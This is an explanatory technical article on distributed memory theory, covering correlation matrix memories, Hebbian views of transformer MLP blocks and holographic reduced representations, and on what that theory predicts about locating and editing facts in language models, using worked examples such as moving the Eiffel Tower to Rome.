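# What distributed memory theory predicts about locating and editing knowledge in neural networks

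## What it means to locate or edit a fact in a neural network

A language model is a neural network that estimates which word comes next in a text. If it is given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", it will normally continue with "Paris". Training on a large amount of text adjusted the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until "Paris" became the most likely continuation. Suppose someone wants the model to answer "Rome" instead, and to change only what follows from the tower being in Rome. To *locate* the fact is to find the part of the network responsible for "Paris", and to *edit* it is to change the weights so that the model answers "Rome". Both assume that one fact can be separated from the rest. This may not be possible in the memories studied by distributed memory theory, a body of work that goes back to the 1970s, because they store many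 items on top of one another in the same weights.

The tower has become a stock example. Friedman and Song (2026) made this edit to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, in *Circuit-Diff*, and "Rome" became the model's top answer. In practice, people edit models to replace false statements with true ones or to remove private ones. Inserting a false statement is a better test, though, because the model is unlikely to have learned it in training, so the answer "Rome" can be attributed to the edit.

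### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list that can contain thousands of numbers. Most of the remaining computation consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices. A weight matrix is a rectangular table of weights used to turn one vector into another. Each number in the output vector is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input vector.

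The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the vector $h$ at one token position changes at layer $l$ as follows:

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ comes from the layer's *attention* block and $m$ from its *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) block. Every block adds its contribution to the same running total, called the *residual stream*. This view of transformers goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A block can't delete what an earlier block added and can at most add a vector that cancels it.

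Attention moves information between positions. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the prediction comes from the vector at the last token, "in", which by itself has nothing to do with Paris; attention has to fetch what the earlier positions hold about the tower. The MLP block handles each position on its own, in two steps. Its *up-projection*, a weight matrix, compares the incoming vector $x$ with one learned pattern for each *hidden neuron*, and the better the match, the more strongly the neuron responds. Its *down-projection*, another weight matrix, holds one vector for each neuron, which the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its response:

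$$m = \sum_j a_j\, w_j, \qquad a_j = \sigma(u_j \cdot x)$$

In this formula, $u_j$ is neuron $j$'s row of the up-projection, $w_j$ is its column of the down-projection, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that typically suppresses negative values. (Many newer models add a gate that rescales each response, but the output is still a sum of columns.) ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced, changes the down-projection, based on the view that this matrix works as a memory that maps one vector to another. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the final position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Paris" gets the highest score.

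### Local and distributed storage

An MLP block might store the Eiffel Tower's city in one hidden neuron that responds only to the tower and whose column pushes the output towards "Paris". This would be *local storage*, in which each item has its own units or weights, used by no other item. Changing the city would then mean rewriting a single column. Alternatively, several hundred neurons might respond to the tower, each of which also responds to other things, and "Paris" might emerge only from the sum of their columns. This would be *distributed storage*, in which each item is spread over many units or weights, and each of these serves many items. The sharing makes editing risky, because changing a weight for one fact can affect the others that use it. Changing a fact spread over ten thousand weights would be tedious, but it would not affect other facts if none of them used those weights.

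The dispute over which of these describes real memories began with brains. From the 1910s the American psychologist Karl Lashley searched for the *engram*, the physical trace that a memory leaves. Thompson, in the encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*, recounts how he destroyed pieces of rats' cortex and tested the animals on mazes. Performance depended on how much tissue he destroyed, above all in difficult mazes, but not on where it was. Lashley called these two principles mass action and equipotentiality, although his own wording of the first, which Liggieri (2026) quotes in *The Influence of "Background Theories"*, restricted it to "some habits". By 1950 he sometimes felt that "the necessary conclusion is that learning is just not possible", but according to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he concluded that memories spread out within functional areas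 of the cortex rather than across the whole brain. Experimenters have since learned to tag the cells active during an experience. *Genetic Mechanisms of Experience-Dependent Neuronal Plasticity* reports that reactivating those cells can set off certain learned behaviours, and inhibiting them can block some memories. A memory stored in scattered cells can therefore survive the removal of tissue and still be located with more precise methods.

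*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) is the classic statement of distributed memory in artificial networks. In the memories it describes, patterns that are not active "do not exist anywhere". The weights can re-create a pattern, but each weight helps store many patterns, so no single pattern can be located in particular weights. The paper also explains how such a memory can store a new pattern without erasing the old ones. Learning changes a very large number of weights very slightly, all in the direction that helps the new pattern. These changes add up for the new pattern, but for an unrelated one some help and others hinder, so they mostly cancel.

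The effects of the weight changes do not cancel for similar patterns. A network trained on the fact that chimpanzees like onions will also tend, to some degree, to output that gorillas like onions, because the patterns for the two apes overlap. Hinton and colleagues called this effect generalisation and considered it a virtue of the scheme, but noted that it is called interference when the task is to remember unrelated items accurately. Interference also occurs when an edit meant to change only the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome changes the network's output for the Louvre's location as well.

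### Three meanings of "where"

The question where a fact is can mean three things, and a different kind of experiment answers each.

Locating a fact can mean finding where one can *read it out*. The experimenter trains a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict the city from the vector at some layer and position. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains the information, but the network may not use it. Meng and colleagues object that probing is dissociated from the network's behaviour, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information.

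Locating a fact can also mean finding where *intervening changes the answer*. The experimenter overwrites a vector in the middle of a run and watches the output. Causal tracing, the best-known such method, garbles the tower's name at the input, then tests which internal vectors restore "Paris" when returned to their original form. This shows that a vector matters to the answer, but not that the weights that produced it hold the fact, since a component may only be collecting or amplifying information from earlier layers. To separate these roles, *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) transplanted small slices of weights, rather than activity, into a base model from a version further trained to follow instructions. The likely sources of the ability lay in shallow layers, while attention in the middle layers gathered the signal and passed it on. The study examined an ability rather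 than a fact, but the distinction between a source and a relay applies to both.

Finally, locating a fact can mean finding where *a change to the weights rewrites it*. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared this with causal tracing. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, tracing placed many of 652 known facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that the usual editing methods change. Edits still worked, and their success was essentially unrelated to where tracing had found the fact. Hase and colleagues offer a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

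Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, an edit can succeed in a layer that never stored the fact. Suppose that layers 5 to 8 contribute a vector $p$ that pushes towards "Paris". An editor changes layer 12 so that, whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up, it adds $r - p$, where $r$ pushes towards "Rome". The total is $r$, and the network answers "Rome". Real networks behave only roughly like this, because the layers in between react to what is already in the stream. The weights that supplied $p$ are unchanged, so "Paris" may come back under any wording that fails to trigger the change in layer 12.

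The effects of an edit also spread beyond the place where it was made. Friedman and Song made 500 edits to Gemma-2-2B, one at a time, and compared the active *features*, the properties of the input that a network represents, before and after. On the edited prompt, 14 per cent of the features active in the edited model had risen, and 3 per cent of those active in the original had fallen, by more than control prompts would explain. In the Eiffel Tower case, the features that vanished were mainly in layers 15 to 25, at the final token. Some of the features that changed were related to the history and geography of the two cities.

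So a fact may be stored in the weights even if the input that should recall it fails to do so. Neuroscientists call the equivalent in brains "silent engrams", which *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* describes as physical traces that natural retrieval cues cannot reach.

### Three standards for an edit

Researchers judge an edit by several tests, because it is easy to make a model answer "Rome" if one ignores the damage. *Edit success* is whether the edited prompt gives the new answer, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" should now yield "Rome". *Generalisation* is whether rewordings do too, so "The city where you will find the Eiffel Tower is" should also yield "Rome". *Locality* is whether unrelated answers stay the same, so "The Louvre is in" should still yield "Paris". Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset for these tests. It contains 21,919 false statements, each with two rewordings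 and about ten prompts on neighbouring subjects, which share the true answer that the edit replaces. They included these neighbours because they found that damage hardly registered on an older benchmark, which draws its control questions from a large pool of unrelated facts.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on the new statement, shows why an edit needs more than one test. When Meng and colleagues applied it to GPT-J, the edits succeeded on 100 per cent of the original prompts and 97 per cent of rewordings. But the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects that still favoured the true answer fell from 83 per cent to 10 per cent. A model edited this way to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would probably also place most other Paris landmarks there.

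An edit's score depends on how success is measured. On CounterFact, an edit counts as a success if "Rome" is now more probable than "Paris", but GPT-2 XL, an older model, meets that condition for 22 per cent of the false statements before any editing. Hase and colleagues use a stricter measure, the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest rise possible. If "Rome" goes from 0.02 to 0.51, the edit scores 0.49/0.98, or one half, on their measure, but counts as a complete success on CounterFact.

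All three tests also leave out much of what follows from a fact. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Italy, a traveller who wants to see it should now book a trip there. The Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands, should stay in Paris, according to the rating guide in *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), and the tower should keep its date of completion. Someone also has to decide whether the tower is still on the Seine before any score can be computed. Even the fact itself is less of a single unit than it seems. Meng and colleagues found that their edits work in only one direction, so changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

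### Two opposing intuitions

Some people hold that nobody can edit one piece of a network's knowledge because that knowledge is spread out. Each weight serves many facts, so changing it for one fact changes it for all of them, as the example of the chimpanzees and gorillas shows. Others answer that the model recalls the fact, so it must be somewhere in the network. The weights are a fixed list of numbers, and the same prompt yields the same scores every time, so some difference in those numbers must separate a model that answers "Paris" from one that answers "Rome". Editing methods have produced such differences by changing a single matrix.

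Each view is partly right. The weights can jointly produce an answer without any small part of them doing so, and the region that holds a fact may be large and hold many other facts too. Hinton and colleagues described their own scheme as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", meaning that a kind of knowledge may have its own module while the items within the module have no separate places. But changing shared weights doesn't always damage other facts. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that interference disappears if the stored patterns are orthogonal, that is, perpendicular to one another as vectors. If the vectors for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are perpendicular where they enter a matrix, an editor can change weights that serve both so that the network places the tower in Rome, without affecting where it places the Louvre. If the two vectors overlap, the same change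 also shifts the network's output for the Louvre toward Rome, and the shift grows with the overlap.

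## Storing facts as a sum of patterns in one matrix

The simplest distributed memory is a single matrix, and we can calculate how far editing one fact in it shifts the answer for another. Kohonen (1972) described this memory in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, and Anderson (1972) described it in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*. Kohonen wanted a store that could find an item from part of its content and survive damage, properties that people then usually associated with holograms. Anderson wanted to model one group of neurons sending signals to another. Both memories store *associations*, which are pairs of vectors in which one, the *key*, should recall the other, the *value*. The key might stand for the Eiffel Tower and the value for Paris.

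### Writing, reading and decoding

To write an association, multiply every component of the value by every component of the key. The products fill a table known as the *outer product*, $v k^\top$, with a row for each component of the value and a column for each component of the key. A *correlation matrix memory* is the sum of these tables, one for each of the $n$ associations:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^\top$$

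In Anderson's model, each entry of $W$ is the strength of a synapse. Learning an association changes that strength in proportion to the product of the activities of the two neurons the synapse connects. Each change depends only on those two neurons, but the resulting memory belongs to the whole group because "traces add together in storage, they are not separated". Adding many associations together in the same matrix is called *superposition in weights*.

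To read the memory, multiply the matrix by a key. Suppose that all keys and values have length 1, so that the dot product of two keys is the cosine of the angle between them. Reading with key $k_m$ then gives

$$W k_m = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_m) = v_m + \sum_{i \neq m} (k_i \cdot k_m)\, v_i$$

The first term is the right value. The rest is *crosstalk*, the unwanted sum of the other stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the key in use. Kohonen noted that recall is perfect if all the keys are perpendicular, since every cosine in the sum is then zero. But a space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a memory with more than $d$ associations always has some crosstalk.

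The readout is therefore usually a mixture, and a last step must pick one answer from it. The usual rule is to score each candidate value by its dot product with the readout and take the highest. Kohonen used a version of this rule to classify patterns, choosing the output element with the strongest signal. A language model does much the same when it scores every token in its vocabulary. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) analyses the memory in this form. Crosstalk makes the answer wrong only if it raises a wrong value's score above the right one's. The *decoding margin* is the right value's score minus the highest score among the wrong values.

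Retrieval can work even when both the key and the matrix are incomplete. Kohonen simulated a memory for patterns on a grid of 140 points, each on or off, and used every pattern as its own key. He stored two patterns in a matrix with 4,000 randomly placed entries instead of the full 19,600. A key that resembled one of the patterns retrieved that pattern, with some gaps that he attributed to the missing entries. In his formulas for a single stored pattern, the noise depends on how many entries remain, not on which ones. Lashley found something similar when he removed pieces of rats' cortex.

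### Two facts in four weights

A memory with two facts is small enough to work through by hand. Let the Eiffel Tower have the key (1, 0) and the Colosseum the key (0.6, 0.8). Let Paris be the value (0.8, 0.6) and Rome the value (-0.6, 0.8). All four vectors have length 1. The two values are perpendicular, but the keys have a cosine of 0.6, as they might if both represented famous buildings in European capitals. The memory is

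$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.36 & -0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.44 & -0.48 \\ 1.08 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

Applying the matrix to the Eiffel Tower's key gives (0.44, 1.08), which is Paris plus 0.6 times Rome. Paris scores 0.8 × 0.44 + 0.6 × 1.08 = 1.0, and Rome scores -0.6 × 0.44 + 0.8 × 1.08 = 0.6. The decoded answer is "Paris", with a decoding margin of 0.4. For the Colosseum's key, Rome scores 1.0 and Paris scores 0.6.

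The fact about the Colosseum is hard to locate in this matrix. Storing it changed all four weights, and the two in the first column also hold the fact about the Eiffel Tower. Storing the Eiffel Tower fact left the second column unchanged only because its key contains a zero. If no key or value contains zeros, every association changes every weight. The two facts also can't be recovered from the weights alone, because different sets of associations can add up to the same matrix. For example, storing the value (0.44, 1.08) under the key (1, 0) and the value (-0.48, 0.64) under the key (0, 1) would produce exactly this one.

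Yet anyone who knows the Colosseum's key and value can subtract their outer product from the matrix, which leaves the matrix as it would be if the fact had never been stored. The subtraction also moves the readout for the Eiffel Tower from (0.44, 1.08) to (0.8, 0.6), a distance of 0.6, which equals the cosine of the two keys. Such a change in the readout of an association that nobody meant to edit is a *collateral change*. Here it is an improvement, because it removes only crosstalk from the Eiffel Tower's readout.

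Even after exact deletion, the Colosseum's key retrieves 0.6 times the value for Paris, so a decoder that always picks the highest-scoring answer will output "Paris". Deletion also has to use the right key. If an editor subtracts the right value under a key whose cosine with the true key is 0.9, a tenth of the value remains at the true key.

Overwriting works the same way, except that the editor adds the difference between the new value and the old one. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome means adding $(v_{\text{Rome}} - v_{\text{Paris}})\,k_{\text{Eiffel}}^\top$. Suppose the memory also holds the Louvre, under a key whose cosine with the Eiffel Tower's is $g$. The edit lowers the Louvre's score for Paris by $g$ and raises its score for Rome by $g$, so Paris's lead over Rome shrinks by $2g$, or 0.4 if the cosine is 0.2. The same edit helps the Colosseum, because its answer was already Rome. The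 facts most at risk are therefore those with similar keys and the same old answer, like the neighbours in CounterFact.

### When related facts have related keys

Anderson's calculations assumed that different traces are uncorrelated, but keys computed from language are correlated because related facts tend to have similar keys. This similarity helps a reworded query find the same fact, but it also adds crosstalk. In *TANSAR*, which introduces an editing system of the same name, Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) work out how correlated keys affect a correlation matrix memory.

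Their theorem on deletion extends the two-fact example to any number of associations. Let $\beta_m$ be the strength with which association $m$ went into the sum. Deleting it changes the readout of any other association $j$ by exactly

$$\Delta_j = -\beta_m\,(k_j \cdot k_m)\, v_m$$

When all strengths equal 1, the length of the collateral change is the absolute value of the cosine between the two keys. The change always lies along the deleted value. It doesn't depend on anything else in the memory, including the number of other facts stored.

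They have a matching result for crosstalk. If the values are random, the expected squared length of the crosstalk, or its energy, is the sum of the squared cosines between the key in use and all the others. A few close neighbours can therefore contribute as much as hundreds of distant ones. To test both results, Abdulla and colleagues generated artificial keys, each combining a direction common to all keys, one of 64 topic directions and a random remainder. Two keys on the same topic had an expected cosine of roughly 0.34. At a width of 1,024, these related keys produced 4.2 to 4.5 times the crosstalk energy of random keys. Centring the keys, which means subtracting their average from each one, removed part of the excess.

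For each kind of key, they then deleted 50 associations from memories of width 1,024 that held 1,024 associations, and measured how far the remaining readouts moved relative to their length.

| Keys | Crosstalk energy | Median change (per cent) | Cosine with nearest neighbour | Change in nearest neighbour (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 7.6 |
| Related | 4.20 | 1.8 | 0.38 | 16.1 |
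| Related, after centring | 2.57 | 1.2 | 0.35 | 18.4 |

The median change is almost the same in all three memories, because most pairs of keys in each are nearly perpendicular. The memories differ in how far the nearest neighbour moved, which with related keys was about nine times the median. Abdulla and colleagues therefore warn that one small collateral change is evidence of a local edit only if the two keys are typical neighbours. A researcher who checks an edit on randomly chosen facts would see the median change and miss most of the damage.

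The percentages are smaller than the cosines because they are relative to the whole readout, including crosstalk. With related keys, a readout is about 2.3 times as long as a value ($\sqrt{1 + 4.2}$), and 0.38 divided by 2.3 is close to the measured 16.1 per cent. Centring reduces the crosstalk, so a shift of a given size is a larger share of the readout. This is why the nearest neighbour seems to change more after centring, although its cosine is lower.

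No deletion changed any decoded answer, even though the crosstalk from related keys is about twice as long as the value it obscures. Decoding depends only on the crosstalk's components along particular values, and in 1,024 dimensions a random vector usually has only a small component along any given direction. The crosstalk's typical contribution to any one score is its length divided by $\sqrt{1024} = 32$, or about 0.06 here.

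Abdulla and colleagues also prove that a deletion never endangers a fact that was provably safe. They certify a fact as safe when a bound on the crosstalk guarantees that the memory will decode it correctly, and deleting another association can only remove terms from that bound. In their tests, the decoding guarantee covered every association when the values were perpendicular and none when they were random, although the memory still decoded at least 98 per cent of associations correctly with random values. The deletion proof does not extend to overwriting, which adds a new value to the sum. All these measurements used artificial keys, so they confirm the algebra but do not show how similar the keys of real facts are inside a language model.

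### The MLP block as a memory

The idea that a transformer's MLP block works as a memory predates the editing methods that rely on it. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treated each hidden neuron as one memory. The neuron's row of the up-projection is the key, and its column of the down-projection is the value, which makes certain next tokens more likely. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and had graduate students look at the 25 passages that activated each neuron most. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. For example, one pattern was passages that end with a range of times.

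Measurements by Geva and colleagues suggest that facts are distributed across neurons rather than stored locally, with one fact per neuron. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least about 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any single neuron in it, so the layer's answer usually came from the sum of its neurons' contributions.

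The other way to read the block is to treat the responses of all its hidden neurons as a single key. The down-projection is then the matrix $W$, and multiplying it by the responses is the reading step of a correlation matrix memory. This is the view behind ROME. It was mainly an analogy for a long time, until Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned it into a theorem in *MLPs are Hebbians*. The title refers to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that a connection between neurons grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. Anderson's rule is of this type, and "Hebbian memory" is another name for a sum of outer products.

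Write $\phi(x)$ for the vector of hidden responses to an input $x$ and $B$ for the down-projection, so that the block computes $\text{MLP}(x) = B\,\phi(x)$. Pick $F$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_F$ as the stored examples, and let $y_i$ be the output that the block itself gives for $x_i$. Now build a correlation matrix memory that stores each $y_i$ under the key $\phi(x_i)$, dividing by $F$ to get an average:

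$$\hat{W} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} y_i\,\phi(x_i)^\top = B\,\hat{\Sigma}, \qquad \hat{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top$$

The second step only substitutes $B\,\phi(x_i)$ for $y_i$. The memory $\hat{W}$ thus differs from the real down-projection by one factor, $\hat{\Sigma}$, the covariance of the hidden responses. If $\hat{\Sigma}$ has an inverse, multiplying by it recovers $B$ exactly. The same result in terms of single examples is

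$$\text{MLP}(z) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} y_i\,K(x_i, z), \qquad K(x, z) = \phi(x)^\top\,\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}\,\phi(z)$$

For any new input $z$, the block's output is a sum of its outputs for the stored examples, each weighted by that example's similarity to $z$. This similarity measure is a *kernel*, so Garcia and colleagues call the block a Hebbian kernel memory. The factor $\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}$ *whitens* the key vectors, which means it rescales them by their covariance so that directions common to many of them no longer dominate the comparison.

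Whitening multiplies the two-fact matrix by the inverse of $k_1 k_1^\top + k_2 k_2^\top$, which gives a matrix with rows (0.8, -1.35) and (0.6, 0.55). The Eiffel Tower's key now reads out exactly (0.8, 0.6) and the Colosseum's exactly (-0.6, 0.8), with no crosstalk. Some crosstalk would remain if the memory held more facts with unrelated values than its keys have dimensions.

The hidden layer can reduce crosstalk even without whitening, by making the keys less alike than the inputs from which it computes them. Nichani and colleagues construct an MLP whose output is approximately a sum of stored values weighted by a power of the cosine between inputs. Garcia and colleagues build a simpler one that approximates the square. Squaring would reduce the similarity between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum from 0.6 to 0.36, while each key's similarity to itself would remain 1. Predictions of the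 side effects of editing the down-projection should therefore use similarity between the hidden neurons' responses, because two facts can look close at the block's input and still have nearly separate keys.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem holds for any MLP block, provided that the covariance of its responses to the chosen examples is invertible, which requires at least as many examples as hidden neurons. The proof doesn't depend on training, so the theorem also applies to a block with random weights. The "stored examples" can even be meaningless strings, because the values are defined as whatever the block outputs for them. Two different sets of examples give different accounts of what the same weights store, and both are correct. The four numbers in the small matrix were ambiguous in the same way. We therefore can't conclude that training stored facts separately just because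 an MLP can be rewritten as a sum over them.

There is some reason to think that training produces sums of this kind. Nichani and colleagues point out that one step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, yields exactly the matrix $\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ if the objective is only to raise the score of each right answer. More generally, each example in plain gradient descent changes the down-projection by an outer product of an error signal and the hidden responses. But each of these terms comes from a single training step, and the same fact may appear in thousands of steps and in many wordings. Later steps also correct for crosstalk left by earlier ones. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that token frequency and correlations between token vectors affect how associations interfere during training. A fact's contribution to the final weights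 therefore need not resemble the outer product that an editor would write for it.

Training can also lead a model to store facts in the overall arrangement of its vectors, rather than as separate links. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to memorise a graph in which long paths branch out from a single root. The training data contained every link between neighbouring points, but complete paths for only some of the endpoints. Given one of the other endpoints, the trained model could produce the whole path from the root. A model that had stored only separate links would have to trace them back from the endpoint to the root before it could choose the first step. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that this should be exponentially hard to learn without guidance on the intermediate steps.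 They found that the model had instead arranged its vectors for the points to reflect distances across the whole graph, even between points that never occurred together in training.

In the simplest version of such a memory, the score for a link between two points is the dot product of their vectors, with no matrix of associations in between. Changing one link therefore requires moving a vector, which also changes that point's score with nearly every other point. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that this interdependence may limit how well anyone can edit or remove knowledge, although their evidence comes from artificial graphs, not facts about the world. Garcia and colleagues also study fact storage only in MLPs that they constructed or trained for the purpose in one-layer transformers, and leave pretrained language models to later work.

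Despite these doubts, one part of the theory holds for any edit that adds $u\,k^\top$ to a down-projection. The edit changes the output for any input $s$ by $(k \cdot s)\,u$, however the matrix came to have its weights. An editor may choose $k$ to overlap less with other keys, as methods that whiten the key do. To delete a fact exactly, the fact must be present as a separate term, and the editor must know the key and value that went into it. A trained model comes with no list of keys and values, so in practice editors have to estimate them from the model's responses to prompts. If language models store facts in the way that Kohonen and Anderson described, then a fact has no place of its own in the weight matrix, anyone who knows its key and value can change it exactly, and the change disturbs other facts in proportion to how similar their keys are to its own.

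## Holographic and vector-symbolic memory

A *holographic memory*, named after the optical hologram, stores several associations in a single vector the same size as the vectors it associates. If those vectors have 512 components, the memory also has 512, compared with 262,144 weights in a correlation matrix memory.

To make a hologram, a photographer splits a laser beam in two. One half bounces off the scene onto a photographic plate, while the other, the reference beam, goes straight to the plate. The plate records the interference between them, which looks nothing like the scene. Shining the reference beam through the plate later recreates the light that came from the scene. Every part of the plate records the whole scene, because light from each point of the scene reaches all of the plate. Cutting away half the plate therefore blurs the picture instead of removing half of it. One plate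 can also store several scenes as values, each with its own reference beam as the key.

### Binding, unbinding and clean-up

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, worked out a version of this for vectors. Its main operation is *binding*, which combines two vectors into a third, so that anyone who has one of the two can recover the other. Plate binds by *circular convolution*:

$$(a \circledast b)_j = \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} a_k\, b_{j-k}$$

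Here $d$ is the number of components, and the subscripts wrap around, so $-1$ means the last component. With three components, the first component of the result is $a_0b_0 + a_1b_2 + a_2b_1$. The products in these sums are the entries of the outer product of $a$ and $b$, which is a $d \times d$ table. Convolution adds them along diagonals that wrap around the table, which compresses $d^2$ numbers into $d$.

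To unbind, convolve the result with the *approximate inverse* of one of the vectors, which has the same components in a different order ($a^*_j = a_{-j}$):

$$a^* \circledast (a \circledast b) \approx b$$

This works if the components are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, which gives each vector a length of about 1. The product $a^* \circledast a$ then has a first component close to 1 and small random numbers everywhere else, and convolving $b$ with (1, 0, 0, ...) returns $b$. But the small numbers add up, so decoding even a single bound pair gives $b$ plus noise about as long as $b$.

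The Fourier transform, which describes a vector as a set of waves, shows where this noise comes from. It turns convolution into ordinary multiplication, wave by wave. An exact inverse divides by the magnitude of each wave, and dividing by magnitudes near zero inflates any other noise in the memory, so Plate usually prefers the approximate inverse. Plate calls a vector *unitary* if all its waves have magnitude 1. For unitary vectors, the two inverses are the same and a single pair comes back exactly.

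Adding several bound pairs gives a *trace*, and unbinding a trace always gives a noisy answer. Plate therefore adds a *clean-up memory*, a separate store of every item that could be an answer. It compares the noisy vector with each item and returns the one with the highest dot product. The trace needs only enough information to identify an item in this store, not to rebuild it. Plate calculates that three pairs drawn from 1,024 known items contain slightly less than 60 bits, which 512 numbers can hold comfortably.

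### A record about France

Suppose that one vector has to hold three facts about France: its capital is Paris, its language is French and its continent is Europe. Give each of the six words a random vector with 512 components, and make the three *roles* (capital, language and continent) unitary. The words that go with them are the *fillers*. The trace is

$$t = \text{capital} \circledast \text{Paris} + \text{language} \circledast \text{French} + \text{continent} \circledast \text{Europe}$$

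Unbinding with the role "capital" gives

$$\text{capital}^* \circledast t = \text{Paris} + \text{capital}^* \circledast \text{language} \circledast \text{French} + \text{capital}^* \circledast \text{continent} \circledast \text{Europe}$$

The last two terms are crosstalk. Their sum is about 1.4 times as long as the vector for Paris but points in a random direction. In the clean-up memory, Paris scores 1, give or take 0.06, and an unrelated item such as Lyon scores 0, give or take 0.08. Damage affects this trace much as it affects a hologram. Setting half of the trace's 512 components to zero roughly halves the scores of all three right answers, but each still scores far higher than the wrong answers.

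Now suppose that France moves its capital to Lyon. The editor subtracts one bound pair and adds another:

$$t' = t - \text{capital} \circledast \text{Paris} + \text{capital} \circledast \text{Lyon}$$

The query for the capital now returns Lyon plus the same crosstalk as before. The edit also changes what the role "language" retrieves, by

$$\text{language}^* \circledast \text{capital} \circledast (\text{Lyon} - \text{Paris})$$

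If the two roles have a cosine of $g$, this change contains $g$ times the difference between Lyon and Paris, as it would in a matrix memory. The rest is a scrambled version of that difference. In a matrix memory, perpendicular keys would reduce the collateral change to zero, but here its length is always about 1.4 because the trace has 512 numbers instead of 262,144. If the roles are perpendicular, the change typically moves the score for French by about 0.06 in either direction, which doesn't affect the answer.

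### When the editor does not know the filler

The edit works because the editor knows exactly which vector to subtract. If the editor wrongly believes that the stored capital is Marseille and subtracts that, the query returns Paris plus Lyon minus Marseille. Paris and Lyon both score about 1, so noise determines which one scores higher.

Subtracting a nearly correct vector does less damage. Suppose the vector that the editor subtracts has a cosine of 0.9 with the stored one. Lyon is then the best match by a wide margin, but a tenth of the old filler remains detectable. The subtraction also leaves a residue with a length of about 0.45. The squared lengths of unrelated residues add up, so five such edits add about as much noise as one whole extra pair.

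With unitary roles, an editor who wants to subtract the memory's answer for "capital" has to run it through the clean-up memory first, which only works if the right filler is on its list. Unbinding loses nothing, so the raw answer still contains the other two facts in scrambled form. Binding that raw answer to the role again reproduces the entire trace, and subtracting it leaves zero.

Plate found related problems when storing a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end, in a single vector. To remove the top item, the procedure uses the clean-up memory to identify it, subtracts it from the vector and unbinds what remains. Unbinding uses only an approximate inverse, so each cycle of adding and removing an item further corrupts the items below. Plate suggested using unitary vectors, or storing parts of the list as separate items that the clean-up memory can restore.

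Similar fillers make clean-up harder. In a simulation with 512 components, Plate encoded the sentence "Mark ate the fish", using vectors for people that were built partly from shared features. A query for who ate gave Mark a score of 0.62, John 0.47 and Paul 0.41. Plate then used the whole sentence as a filler in "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". Querying who ate without first cleaning up the inner sentence gave Mark 0.27 and Paul 0.23. Clean-up would still reject unrelated words at these scores, but a small error in an edit could make it return Paul instead of Mark.

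### Tensor products and other schemes

Plate's method is a compressed form of Paul Smolensky's earlier *tensor product representations* (1990), which bind each role to its filler by taking their outer product and then add the results together. For pairs, this is the same sum as in a correlation matrix memory. If the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, unbinding can be exact. But the representations grow quickly with each added vector, and binding three vectors of 512 components each takes about 134 million numbers. Because of this growth, Smolensky suggested a fixed limit on how deeply structures could nest.

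Vector-symbolic architectures represent symbols as long vectors and combine them by binding and addition. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) describes about a dozen such schemes, most of which keep the vector size fixed.

| Scheme | Binding | Unbinding | Size of a bound pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor products | Outer product | Multiply by the role vector | $d^2$ |
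| Holographic reduced representations | Circular convolution | Convolve with the approximate inverse | $d$ |
| Multiply-add-permute | Multiply component by component | Multiply again | $d$ |
| Binary spatter codes | Exclusive or (1 where two bits differ) | Exclusive or again | $d$ |
| Matrix binding of additive terms | Multiply the filler by a matrix for the role | Multiply by the inverse matrix | Usually $d$ |

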